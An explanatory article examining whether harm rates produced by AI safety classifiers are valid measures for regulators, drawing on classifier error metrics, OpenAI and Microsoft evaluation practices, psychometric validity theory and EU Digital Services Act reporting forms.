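# Do harm rates computed by safety classifiers measure what regulators intend?

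## How a safety classifier produces a harm rate

A harm rate is the share of items on an AI service or online platform that count as harmful. The items may be a chatbot's responses, users' messages, the users themselves or views of a post. Companies publish these rates and send them to regulators. People can't read millions of conversations by hand, so a program called a safety classifier, often itself a language model, does most of the counting. It labels each piece of content harmful or harmless, usually under headings such as violence, self-harm or hate. The rate becomes a compliance metric when a company offers it as evidence that it has met a legal duty or a safety commitment.

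Suppose a chatbot company reports, based on a safety classifier, that 0.5% of its responses last quarter were harmful, and a regulator must decide whether to open an inquiry. On a service that sends ten million responses a day, that rate would mean 50,000 harmful ones daily. The regulator needs to know how the company arrived at the figure, because the true rate could be lower if the classifier raised thousands of false alarms, or higher if it missed most of the harm. The responses may even come from a test and never have been shown to users.

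### From a definition to a percentage

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI calculated the rate at which its GPT-5.4 model misbehaved in ChatGPT.

The first step was to write a taxonomy, a list of harm categories with a definition for each. It had 20 entries. "Violence" meant disallowed depictions of graphic violence or physical injury. Helping a user who wants to hurt someone fell under a separate entry, "violent wrongdoing". A reader who saw only the violence rate could easily assume that it covered both.

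The team next excluded several kinds of ChatGPT traffic, such as business accounts and conversations with attached files, and drew about 700,000 conversations uniformly at random from the remaining traffic over two weeks in March 2026. The classifier was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking. It judged only the last response in each conversation, using a fixed written prompt for each category.

Many classifiers return a score between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose a threshold above which an item counts as flagged. The choice of cutoff can matter a great deal even when a model offers only a few labels. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) ran it on their own test set. It flagged 29.3% of the harmless requests when they counted "controversial" as harmful,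 and 5.9% when they didn't. With a grader that writes only "yes" or "no", the wording of the prompt acts as the threshold, so readers of the final rate have no threshold value to ask about.

The harm rate is then the number of flagged items divided by the total. For violence, Williams and colleagues got 13.7 per 100,000 assistant turns (a turn is one response by the model), which comes to about 96 responses in a sample of 700,000. The rate also depends on whether responses or conversations are counted. If a company flags 50 responses out of 10,000, and they occur in 40 of 2,000 conversations, it can correctly report either 0.5% of responses or 2% of conversations.

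### The kinds of classifier, and who supplies them

The oldest design still in wide use is a model trained on labelled examples, with the taxonomy built in. Some are tiny by current standards, such as the 124-million-parameter version of Bielik Guard, a classifier for Polish. Iris Content Guard, which the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, has 28.7 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active for any one token. It processes a conversation in one pass and returns 14 scores, one per harm category, without writing any text. Such models take little compute to run over large volumes of logs, but a company that wants a different definition of harm has to retrain the model or find another.

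A language model prompted with a policy avoids that problem. The company writes its rules in plain language, puts them in the prompt and asks for a verdict. General-purpose models can do this, and some developers have trained models specially for it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the online-safety organisation ROOST, describes gpt-oss-safeguard, one of these specialised models, as "bring-your-own-policy". This flexibility can require a lot of computation. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item at its highest effort setting, mostly reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning doesn't guarantee better labels either. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

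Some organisations combine the verdicts of several graders, which are safety classifiers that score a model's answers in a test. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses a tuned ensemble of safety models to score its AILuminate benchmark. A classifier used alone can also depend on a panel of language models. One such panel labelled much of the training data for Iris Content Guard. When Ovalle and colleagues compared those labels with the majority view of three human annotators, they matched on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. A different panel of three language models labelled the responses in their test set. They report that Iris catches 93.2% of harmful responses under a certain limit on false alarms, where "harmful" means that at least two of those three models labelled the response harmful.

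A classifier's vendor may be the company whose product it measures, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT. It may also be a firm that sells the service, or an outside body like MLCommons, which keeps 12,000 of its test prompts per language private. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the vendor may not be the one who defines harm. A company that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard gets the model from OpenAI but writes its own policy defining what counts as harm. A regulator then needs to know who wrote the policy as well as who built the classifier.

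### Four possible outcomes

A classifier can make a mistake by flagging a harmless response or missing a harmful one. Evaluators find these errors by comparing its labels with reference labels, which are usually human judgements of the same responses. In a sample of 10,000 responses, for example, 40 might be harmful according to the reference labels, while the classifier flags 50.

| | Harmful (reference label) | Harmless (reference label) | Total |
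|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 30 true positives | 20 false positives | 50 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 false negatives | 9,940 true negatives | 9,950 |
| **Total** | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

The company in the example reports a harm rate of 0.5%, because the classifier flagged 50 of 10,000 items. This rate is the flagged share, which is not corrected for the classifier's mistakes. The prevalence, the true share of harmful items, is 40 out of 10,000, or 0.4%.

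Three further measures describe the classifier's mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it does not flag, here 9,940 of 9,960, or about 99.8%. Developers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here about 67%.

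In this table the flagged share is fairly close to the true rate only by chance, because the 20 false alarms partly offset the 10 misses. A more cautious classifier might also flag 50 responses, 45 of them correctly, on a service where 200 of the 10,000 responses are harmful. Its precision would be 90%, which looks much better, but the reported rate would again be 0.5% when the true rate is 2%. The statistical methods for correcting a reported rate need an estimate of the classifier's errors, which can't be calculated from the flagged share.

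Companies and researchers often check only precision, since that requires people to review only the flagged texts. *Bielik Guard* (2026) compares four classifiers on Polish user prompts this way, with annotators judging each by its own taxonomy. Precision ranged from 77.65% for Bielik Guard to 11.36% for a small version of Qwen3Guard, which means nearly nine in ten of the latter's flags were false alarms. The annotators labelled only flagged texts, so the comparison gives no recall, and any of the four classifiers could have missed a large amount of harm.

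### Blocking, testing and estimating

Companies use safety classifiers for at least three jobs: blocking harmful content before a user sees it, grading a model's answers in a test before release, and estimating how much harm occurs in live use. Most people would take "harm rate" to mean the last of these. TSPA, the professional association for trust and safety workers, treats this estimate as the starting point for judging whether safety measures work, because a platform needs to know the baseline prevalence of a harm before it can show a reduction. The same software can do all three jobs, but the qualities that suit it to one can make it worse at another.

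Blocking requires a quick, inexpensive decision on every item, and each false alarm hinders somebody with a legitimate question. A company will therefore often accept some misses to keep false alarms down. In the table above, the filter blocks all 50 flagged responses and delivers the other 9,950. If the company then runs the same classifier at the same threshold over the delivered responses, the classifier will flag nothing. The company could report a harm rate of zero even though 10 harmful responses had reached users, because the classifier missed them both times.

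A high test score also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work well at a different threshold. Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model prompted with the same policy. Their F1 scores on harmful requests were almost identical, at 88.8% for Iris and 88.5% for DeepSeek. The team then set each model's threshold so that it flagged no more than 5% of harmless requests, as a company with few human reviewers might. At that setting, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. According to the team, a reasoning model tends to give scores very close to 0 or 1, so real violations and false alarms get similar scores and a stricter threshold removes both.

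The usual default threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, reports that F1 for two fine-tuned safety models peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. That result identifies the best threshold only for F1 on that test set. About a quarter of the responses in the test set by Ovalle and colleagues were harmful, and the share in live traffic is far smaller. At its default threshold, Iris flagged 5.8% of the harmless responses in the test. At that rate, the 9,960 harmless responses in the table would produce nearly 580 false alarms. Even if the classifier also caught all 40 harmful responses, the company would report a harm rate of about 6%, some fifteen times the true rate. The real error might well be smaller, since the test includes deliberately borderline items that ordinary users seldom produce.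 Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose a threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

A grader that is too strict with every model will usually still rank the better model higher, even though its estimates of their harm rates are too high. Most AILuminate grades compare a system with a reference system. "Good", for instance, means between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as the reference. The top grade, "Excellent", instead sets an absolute limit of fewer than 0.1% violating responses. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 500, a perfectly safe system would score 0.2% and miss that grade.

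The largest gap between testing and estimating comes from the items themselves. Before a release, OpenAI grades its models on difficult examples drawn from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built this test around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and that it runs the test without the extra safeguards of the live product. It warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic." Williams and colleagues make it possible to see how unrepresentative such rates are, because they give both numbers for GPT-5.4:

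| Category | Unsafe answers on difficult prompts | Flagged in live use, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

For violence, the test figure is more than a thousand times the live one. No single conversion factor would turn test figures into live ones, because sexual content scored better than violence on the test but appeared eight times as often in live use. The two categories with perfect test scores also still occurred among real users.

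The test was also poor at predicting whether live rates would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the live rate for a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The difficult prompts predicted the direction of change correctly in 7 of them. Three of the six failures were for extremism, where every model had scored 0.0% and the test therefore predicted no change. Their method, which replays recent real conversations and has the new model write the next response, predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases. However, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. Companies therefore still need tests designed to find rare and severe harms.

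The regulator's 0.5% figure would be an excellent result as a failure rate for violence on OpenAI's difficult prompts, but as a share of live responses it would be about 36 times the rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4.

### A commercial example: Microsoft's "defect rate"

Companies can buy a system that does this from Microsoft, which sells it as part of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications on the Azure cloud. The customer submits a set of questions and responses, and language models hosted by Microsoft score each response from 0 to 7 for the severity of violent, sexual, self-harm or hateful content. By default, a response passes if it scores 3 or below. The service then reports a "defect rate", which Microsoft defines as the percentage of items in the test dataset that exceed the severity threshold.

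The customer can change that threshold, and Microsoft suggests considering this in fields that treat some content as more sensitive than other fields do. Suppose 970 of 1,000 responses score 3 or less for hateful content, 25 score 4 or 5, and 5 score 6 or 7. The default threshold gives a defect rate of 3%. Raising the threshold to 5 lowers the rate to 0.5% for the same responses, because it no longer counts those in the band Microsoft calls "medium", which includes direct insults and slurs against social groups.

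The customer also chooses whether the responses come from their own dataset or from a simulator in which one language model attacks the application to provoke bad answers. Either way, the result is a percentage called a defect rate. It measures how often real users encounter harmful content only if the responses come from a dataset that fairly represents real use. Microsoft still lists sharing the results with auditors and compliance staff among the intended uses.

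Microsoft says the service works best in English, that its hate metric does not yet cover disability, sexuality or religion, and that its concepts of sexual, violent and self-harm content are less developed than its concept of hate. To check quality, Microsoft had people and the automated grader label the same material, including 500 short English texts for each type of risk, but the guidelines the two followed had diverged. It reports high agreement for self-harm and sexual content and lower agreement for violence and hate, but gives no figures. It measured agreement at three levels of strictness, the loosest of which allowed the two scores to differ by two points. Under that rule, a human score of 5 and a machine score of 3 count as agreement, even though at the default threshold the response fails by the human's score and passes by the machine's.

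## What construct validity means and how it is tested

Microsoft checked its grader against human scores, which it treated as the standard. That is a fair test of whether the grader imitates reviewers, but it can't settle whether the resulting rate measures users' exposure to harm, which is what a regulator cares about. A reviewer's label is only one indirect sign of that exposure. Psychologists met the same difficulty when they began testing for traits such as anxiety and intelligence. They use the word "construct" for something they want to measure but can't observe. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

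### Constructs without a criterion

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare it with a criterion, an outcome that people already accept as the real thing. An employer who selects workers with a block-handling test can later check how well they do the job. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered cases where no such outcome exists. In one of their examples, a researcher checks a test for "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings. If the test finds no rigidity in a patient whom a psychiatrist rated as rigid, the psychiatrist might explain that the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. But that rating also rests on a small sample of behaviour, and there is no reason to trust it more than the test. A reviewer who reads one chatbot answer, without knowing who asked or what they did next, is in much the same position as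 the psychiatrist.

Cronbach and Meehl proposed replacing the single criterion with a set of predictions. The researcher states how the construct should relate to other things, some of them observable, and then checks as many of those relations as possible. Cronbach and Meehl called the stated relations a nomological network. In their illustration, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. Scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. Of the two explanations, only anxiety fits all of these results.

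By the same reasoning, if a chatbot's self-harm rate tracks users' exposure to self-harm content, it should rise when the company switches off the self-harm filter and barely change when the model merely starts writing longer answers.

The method works only if the people who use a score agree on what the construct means. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who also counts repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. OpenAI's narrow violence category leaves room for the same disagreement. A classifier that perfectly detected gory descriptions would be valid by OpenAI's definition but invalid for a regulator who also counts help with attacking someone as violence.

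They also discuss how coaching affects a test's validity. If coaching raises pupils' scores and improves their schoolwork, the test still reflects their ability. If only the scores rise, the test's validity is poor. Similarly, when a company retrains its model until the harm rate falls, a regulator can ask whether any other indicator of harm fell too.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in scores comes from something irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% (0.60 squared) of the variation reflects creativity. The estimated share due to creativity is therefore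 between 36% and 84%.

### Several traits, several methods

Two scores can agree because they measure the same trait or because they come from the same method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed how to tell these apart. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in a grid. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent evidence), and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits do, even when those share a method (discriminant evidence).

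Most of their examples fail the test. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a classmate who thinks well of a child rates the child highly on every trait. A harm grader could show a similar effect. If it reacts to a crude tone, its rates for hate, harassment and violence will rise and fall together whatever the responses contain.

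Campbell and Fiske used the same idea to separate validity from reliability, the consistency of a measurement when it is repeated. They placed the two on a continuum, where agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability and agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. For example, Iris Content Guard's developers checked the classifier's labels for responses against the verdicts of three language models. Language models resemble each other more than they resemble trained human reviewers or user complaints, so this comparison is closer to a test of reliability than readers might assume from the word "accuracy".

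### A grader that is consistent and wrong

Suppose a grader flags every response that contains the word "kill". It is perfectly reliable, because it returns the same labels every time it runs on the same 1,000 responses. Of those responses, 50 are harmful, and 5 of the 50 contain the word. Another 45 harmless responses contain it because they are about killing weeds or a frozen computer process. The grader therefore flags 50 responses, and the company reports a harm rate of 5%. That rate is correct by coincidence, since the grader found only 5 of the 50 harmful responses.

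Next month more programmers sign up, and the harmless responses containing "kill" double to 90 per 1,000. The reported rate rises to 9.5%, while the amount of harm stays the same. Suppose instead that the harmful responses without the word double from 45 to 90. The true rate rises to 9.5%, but the company still reports 5%. Rerunning the grader would not reveal either problem.

Crude strategies can outscore AI models on some published tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audits four safety benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are safe. A baseline that answered "unsafe" every time beat five of the models on R-Judge. Its answers were perfectly consistent but did not distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

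### Whether validity belongs to the test or to its use

By the 1990s many measurement theorists had stopped calling tests themselves valid. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score and the actions they base on it. On this view the same harm rate could be good evidence that a new filter worked and poor evidence that one company's chatbot is safer than another's. Messick also applied the principle to social indicators such as school dropout rates, so it extends naturally to harm rates. In health research, *The argument-based approach to validity* (Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) objects to the common advice to "use a valid measure" for the same reason. A vendor that advertises a "validated" classifier has not said which traffic it validated the classifier on or which claim the validation supports.

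Messick named two ways a score can go wrong. One is construct underrepresentation, where the measure is too narrow, as when a harm rate leaves out conversations with attached files. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the construct raises or lowers the score, as the frozen computer processes did above. Both occur to some degree in every assessment.

More controversially, Messick's theory treats the harmful consequences of using a measure as evidence against its validity when they result from a fault in the measurement. Suppose a company stops its chatbot from discussing suicide at all, and its self-harm rate drops, but people in distress no longer get any help from it. If the classifier had been counting supportive conversations as harmful, Messick would treat the loss of help as evidence against the rate's validity. If the classifier was accurate and the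 regulator had set a target that encouraged companies to avoid the topic, he would call it a problem of social policy.

Michael Kane, like Messick a researcher at the American testing organisation ETS, gave this view a more practical form. For Kane, validating a score means writing out the argument that leads from the observations to the conclusion, and then checking whether every step holds. For the chatbot company that reports a rate of 0.5%, the argument might run as follows:

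1. The classifier's flags match the company's written definition of harm closely enough that the flagged share is near the true share in the sample.
2. The sample represents the responses that users received.
3. The company's definition covers what the law means by harm.
4. A rate of this size is a good reason to open an inquiry, or not to.

Even excellent evidence for the first two steps does not support the third. Kane also points out that an interpretation can be valid even when a use based on it is not. A regulator could accept the 0.5% as accurate and still refuse to rank companies by it.

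Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought the whole discussion of validity had gone wrong. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This definition makes validity a property of the test again, and correlation is not enough to establish it. If swearing and bullying on a platform rose and fell together only because both increase during school holidays, a count of swear words would correlate well with bullying without measuring it.

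Their first condition is hard for any overall harm rate to meet. Once people agree on what a threat is, a response either contains one or doesn't, but it's much less clear that threats, bad medical advice and leaked addresses share a single attribute, harm, that could cause a classifier's scores. A total across those categories may still be useful, as a consumer price index is, but by this standard it summarizes several measurements, and its value depends on the weight given to each category.

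Other critics accept that test uses need defending but want to separate that task from validation. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that the field has suffered because the word "validity" covers two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and for what people do with it. Shepard (2016) disagrees, arguing that people always design a test for some purpose, so validation should examine that particular use.

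For a regulator, the dispute is partly about vocabulary, because either way someone has to show both that the number tracks harm and that acting on it makes sense. Cizek's division still helps decide who must provide which evidence. A vendor can show how well its classifier detects threats, but the regulator has to justify 0.5% as the trigger for an inquiry, because the regulator chose it.

### Five checks for a harm rate

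Put together, these theories give a regulator five kinds of evidence to ask for.

| Evidence | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the categories and the sampled items cover the intended harm | A self-harm category that omits eating disorders is too narrow if the regulator meant to include them. |
| Convergent | Whether a different method gives a similar answer | Trained reviewers read a random sample of conversations and arrive at about the same rate as the classifier. |
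| Discriminant | Whether the rate stays put when only something else changes | The hate rate does not rise when users merely swear more. |
| Predictive | Whether the rate forecasts something that matters | Months with a higher fraud rate tend to precede months with more fraud complaints. |
| Consequential | What happens once people act on the rate | The self-harm rate falls without the chatbot turning away people who ask for help. |

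Companies seldom publish all five. OpenAI's comparison of pre-release tests with live traffic is predictive evidence, and OpenAI was unusually candid in publishing it, since it showed that results on the difficult prompts were a poor predictor of changes in live use. But the outcome OpenAI tried to predict was also a classifier-based rate. If the classifier misses some kind of harm in both the tests and live traffic, the prediction can succeed and a regulator will still learn nothing about that harm. Complaints or reports of injury would be a more independent outcome, though they are also incomplete, because many people who are harmed never report it.

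### How the theory reached AI

These ideas entered AI research largely through work on fairness. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Jacobs and Wallach used measurement theory in 2021 to show that common fairness metrics often conflate an abstract idea with the formula used to measure it. For example, a lending model that approves equal shares of two groups satisfies one such formula, demographic parity, but people disagree about whether such a model treats the groups fairly.

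In the same year Raji and colleagues turned to benchmarks that researchers present as tests of general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) counts them among several groups who have asked benchmark developers to justify the link between a score and the ability it is meant to reflect. Wallach and colleagues (2025) treated the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of measurement in social science. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) summarises Wallach and colleagues' scheme, which has four levels. For a harm rate, the first is the background concept, such as the loose public idea of a chatbot harming people. The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition like an entry in OpenAI's taxonomy. The third is the instrument, which here includes the classifier, its threshold and the sample.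 The last is the measurement itself, the 0.5%. The scheme helps to locate a disagreement. For example, a regulator who objects to what the taxonomy leaves out disagrees with the systematised concept, so a better classifier won't resolve the objection.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. A keyword search and a language model narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 522, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection. About 78% of the 445 papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers gave "harmlessness" as an example of a contested target. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. When comparing models, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests,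 so readers of the rest couldn't easily tell a real difference from noise.

The review also reports measurement problems of its own. The screening model scored an F1 of 84% on 50 papers that people had also labelled. When second reviewers repeated 46 of the assessments, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the individual percentages are approximate. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and most of the rest tested abilities such as reasoning or coding.

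### Testing safety benchmarks directly

Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied Campbell and Fiske's grid to AI safety. They chose five benchmarks whose harm categories all came from AI companies' usage policies. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer (the grader together with its instructions and scale) and ran all 25 combinations of prompts and scorer on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that answer, so differences between the scorers' grades couldn't come from differences in the models' behaviour.

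Five scorers gave very different harm rates for the same answers to prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark. The benchmark's own scorer rated about 97% of the answers unsafe, JailbreakBench's rated about 12% unsafe, and the other three gave rates of roughly 29%, 35% and 45%. The first counts almost any attempt at an answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful details. Across the experiment, changing the scorer moved the rates more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points against 9.9. That pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. The language models behind the scorers were also old and weak by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models would follow the scorers' instructions more faithfully, but those instructions would still set different criteria for an unsafe answer.

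Lenient and strict scorers mostly put the safest and least safe models in the same order. In the middle of the ranking, one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places depending on the combination.

The researchers then used the grid of traits and methods. For each harm category, they calculated the correlation between different benchmarks' rankings of the models, and compared it with the correlation between a single benchmark's rankings on different categories. In a valid measure the first correlation should be higher, and it was in four of ten categories. The benchmarks agreed fairly well on concrete misuse such as fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate, where the judgment depends heavily on context.

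Thirteen models is a small sample, and failing this test is ambiguous because the categories may actually be correlated. A model that became generally cautious in training will probably refuse requests for both fraud and hate speech. But general caution can't explain why two benchmarks disagree about which models handle privacy badly. A regulator who compares two companies' privacy rates from different classifiers has little reason to trust the ranking.

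Safety scores can also reflect general ability, because a more knowledgeable model may recognise dangerous requests more often or may be better at the test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* examines this for AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. After the analysis controlled for two tests of knowledge, AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). This is the kind of convergent evidence Campbell and Fiske wanted, but the interval around that correlation ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so the relationship could be weak or almost perfect.

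### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) is the broadest review of safety benchmarks specifically. The team searched conference papers and preprints for "benchmark" together with terms such as safety, bias, privacy or red teaming, and discarded those that didn't introduce a safety benchmark. They coded the rest in batches. New patterns stopped appearing after 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the result. This procedure is good at finding which kinds of weakness exist, but it doesn't produce a random sample, and the team describes the exact counts as indicative.

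Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) tested only risks that their developers had defined in advance, using preset prompts or triggers. Another 33 searched for new forms of a familiar risk, for example by generating new attacks automatically. Only two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour. In Messick's terms, this is underrepresentation. Harm rates have the same problem because they count only the harms in the classifier's taxonomy. A classifier with 20 categories can return zero in all of them in the same month that users discover a new kind of harm.

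Most benchmarks (166, or 79%) relied mainly or wholly on a binary result such as pass or fail. A rate computed from such results counts a mild insult the same as instructions for a weapon. The rate could therefore fall when many trivial violations are replaced by fewer grave ones. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the choice of levels.

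Yu and colleagues suggest bringing test scores closer to real exposure by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, refused 80.6% of the sexual requests and 84.8% of the violent or extremist ones in a benchmark. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content made up 5.93% and violence or extremism 0.79%. The estimated exposure is therefore about 1.15% for sexual content and 0.12% for violence or extremism, nearly a tenfold difference despite similar refusal rates.

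The calculation assumes that a model fails as often on ordinary users' requests as on the benchmark's, which the figures for GPT-5.4 make doubtful. It also counts every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. Yu and colleagues offer the method as a rough aid to interpretation, and it is better for showing that prevalence matters than for estimating a rate that a company could report.

Even a perfect estimate of exposure would not measure what happens to people. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles, from 257 papers. More than half assessed the model and 43% assessed its output, while about a quarter assessed the interaction between users and output. Many had no guidance on what value should count as unacceptable. Deciding that value is the last step in Kane's argument and the one a regulator can least avoid.

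### Does validity theory ask too much?

Cronbach and Meehl wrote for scientists who could spend decades refining an idea like anxiety, and they held that researchers can at best adopt a construct, never prove it correct. An official with a deadline and thirty companies to supervise can't study every figure that way, and a company could exploit such a standard by answering every criticism of its rate with a promise of further research. Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice*, though sympathetic to Kane's method, acknowledges that it can become so complex that people give up on validation altogether. But the paper holds that the method has a simple core, which is to make a logical case and collect evidence that could support or refute it.

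Kane holds that the evidence required depends on the claim, and that more ambitious claims need more support. "Our classifier flagged 0.5% of the responses we sampled" is a modest claim, which a regulator can check with the logs and a description of the sample. "About 0.5% of our responses broke our policy" also requires an estimate of the classifier's errors, which takes some human labelling. "Our users rarely encounter harm" requires evidence about the definition of harm and about every part of the service that the sample left out. A claim does not need every conceivable study, however. Messick accepted that some evidence may be impossible to obtain, provided that the remaining evidence makes a compelling case.

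This answers most of the objection, but a company can still easily imply a strong claim while defending only a modest one. Modest claims are easier to defend and, as Kane says, less useful. A company can publish the first statement under the title "harm rate" and let readers infer the third. The regulator can prevent this by stating which claim it intends to rely on and asking for the evidence that claim needs.

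How much evidence a regulator needs also depends on the decision. A regulator that opens an inquiry because of a 0.5% rate commits only to asking more questions, so a count and a rough estimate of the errors may be enough. If it closes an inquiry because the rate is only 0.5%, it is accepting that users rarely encounter harm, which requires evidence for every step of Kane's argument.

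## What the laws ask companies to report

Laws that require companies to report numbers rarely state which claim those numbers should support. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. A California law requires companies that run companion chatbots to count how often they refer users to a crisis line. A Chinese standard sets pass marks for a model's answers to test questions. Only one field in the EU's forms is directly about how much harm people encounter, and companies fill it in with free text. A reader might still take any of the figures above as a sign of that harm.

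### The EU's accuracy indicators

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, from hosting companies to social networks. Article 15(1)(e) requires each of them to describe the automated systems it uses to moderate content, state their precise purposes and safeguards, and give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42(2)(c) requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give these indicators for each official language of the member states. Very large platforms report every six months and other companies once a year. Micro and small enterprises don't have to report unless they run a very large platform.

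The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the forms. The purposes listed in its recitals are transparency, accountability, effective scrutiny of moderation decisions, and reports that readers can compare across companies. Very large platforms had to use the forms for the second half of 2025. Companies must publish each report within two months after the period it covers ends.

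For each type of moderation system, a company must enter its accuracy, precision and recall as numbers between 0 and 1. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions to remove something or leave it up that were right. The Commission provides no formula for any of the three. Its instructions require the accuracy field to show "the accuracy of the content moderation measures taken by automated means", which is circular, and they don't define precision or recall. They also don't specify how many items a company should check, how it should choose them or who should label them.

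The instructions ask for all three figures "for automatically removed content", and for recall this makes little sense. Recall depends on the harmful items that the system missed, and those are by definition still online. Take the earlier example of 10,000 items, of which 40 are harmful, and suppose they are posts on a platform. The classifier flags 50 posts, 30 of them correctly, and the platform removes all 50. The three figures depend on which posts the company includes:

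| | Calculated on all 10,000 posts | Calculated on the 50 removed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.7% | 60% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 75% | 100% |

If a company measures only the posts it removed, accuracy equals precision, and recall is 100% for any system that removes at least one harmful post. If it measures all posts, accuracy is nearly perfect because almost all posts are harmless. A system that removed nothing would score 99.6%. A company could also count a removal as a mistake only when a user complained and won. If users got 5 of the 20 wrongly removed posts restored, the company would report an accuracy of 90%.

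The instructions also leave open who decides whether a removal was correct. They refer to classifiers that identify "illegal or incompatible content", where "incompatible" means that the content breaks the company's own terms. If a platform bans all nudity and its classifier removes a lawful nude photograph, the removal is correct under the platform's rules. On the forms, companies count removals of illegal content separately from removals for breaking their terms, but they don't separate the two when they report accuracy. A company that runs one classifier for hate speech, fraud and terrorist content can report a single precision figure for all three.

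The forms also have a gap for decisions that people and software make together. Companies report how many measures they took solely by automated means and how many they took without automated means. Often a classifier flags a post and a person confirms the removal, which belongs in neither count if the instructions are read literally. The accuracy figures may also leave out classifiers that only select posts for human review or rank them lower in users' feeds, because those figures cover content that the system removed automatically.

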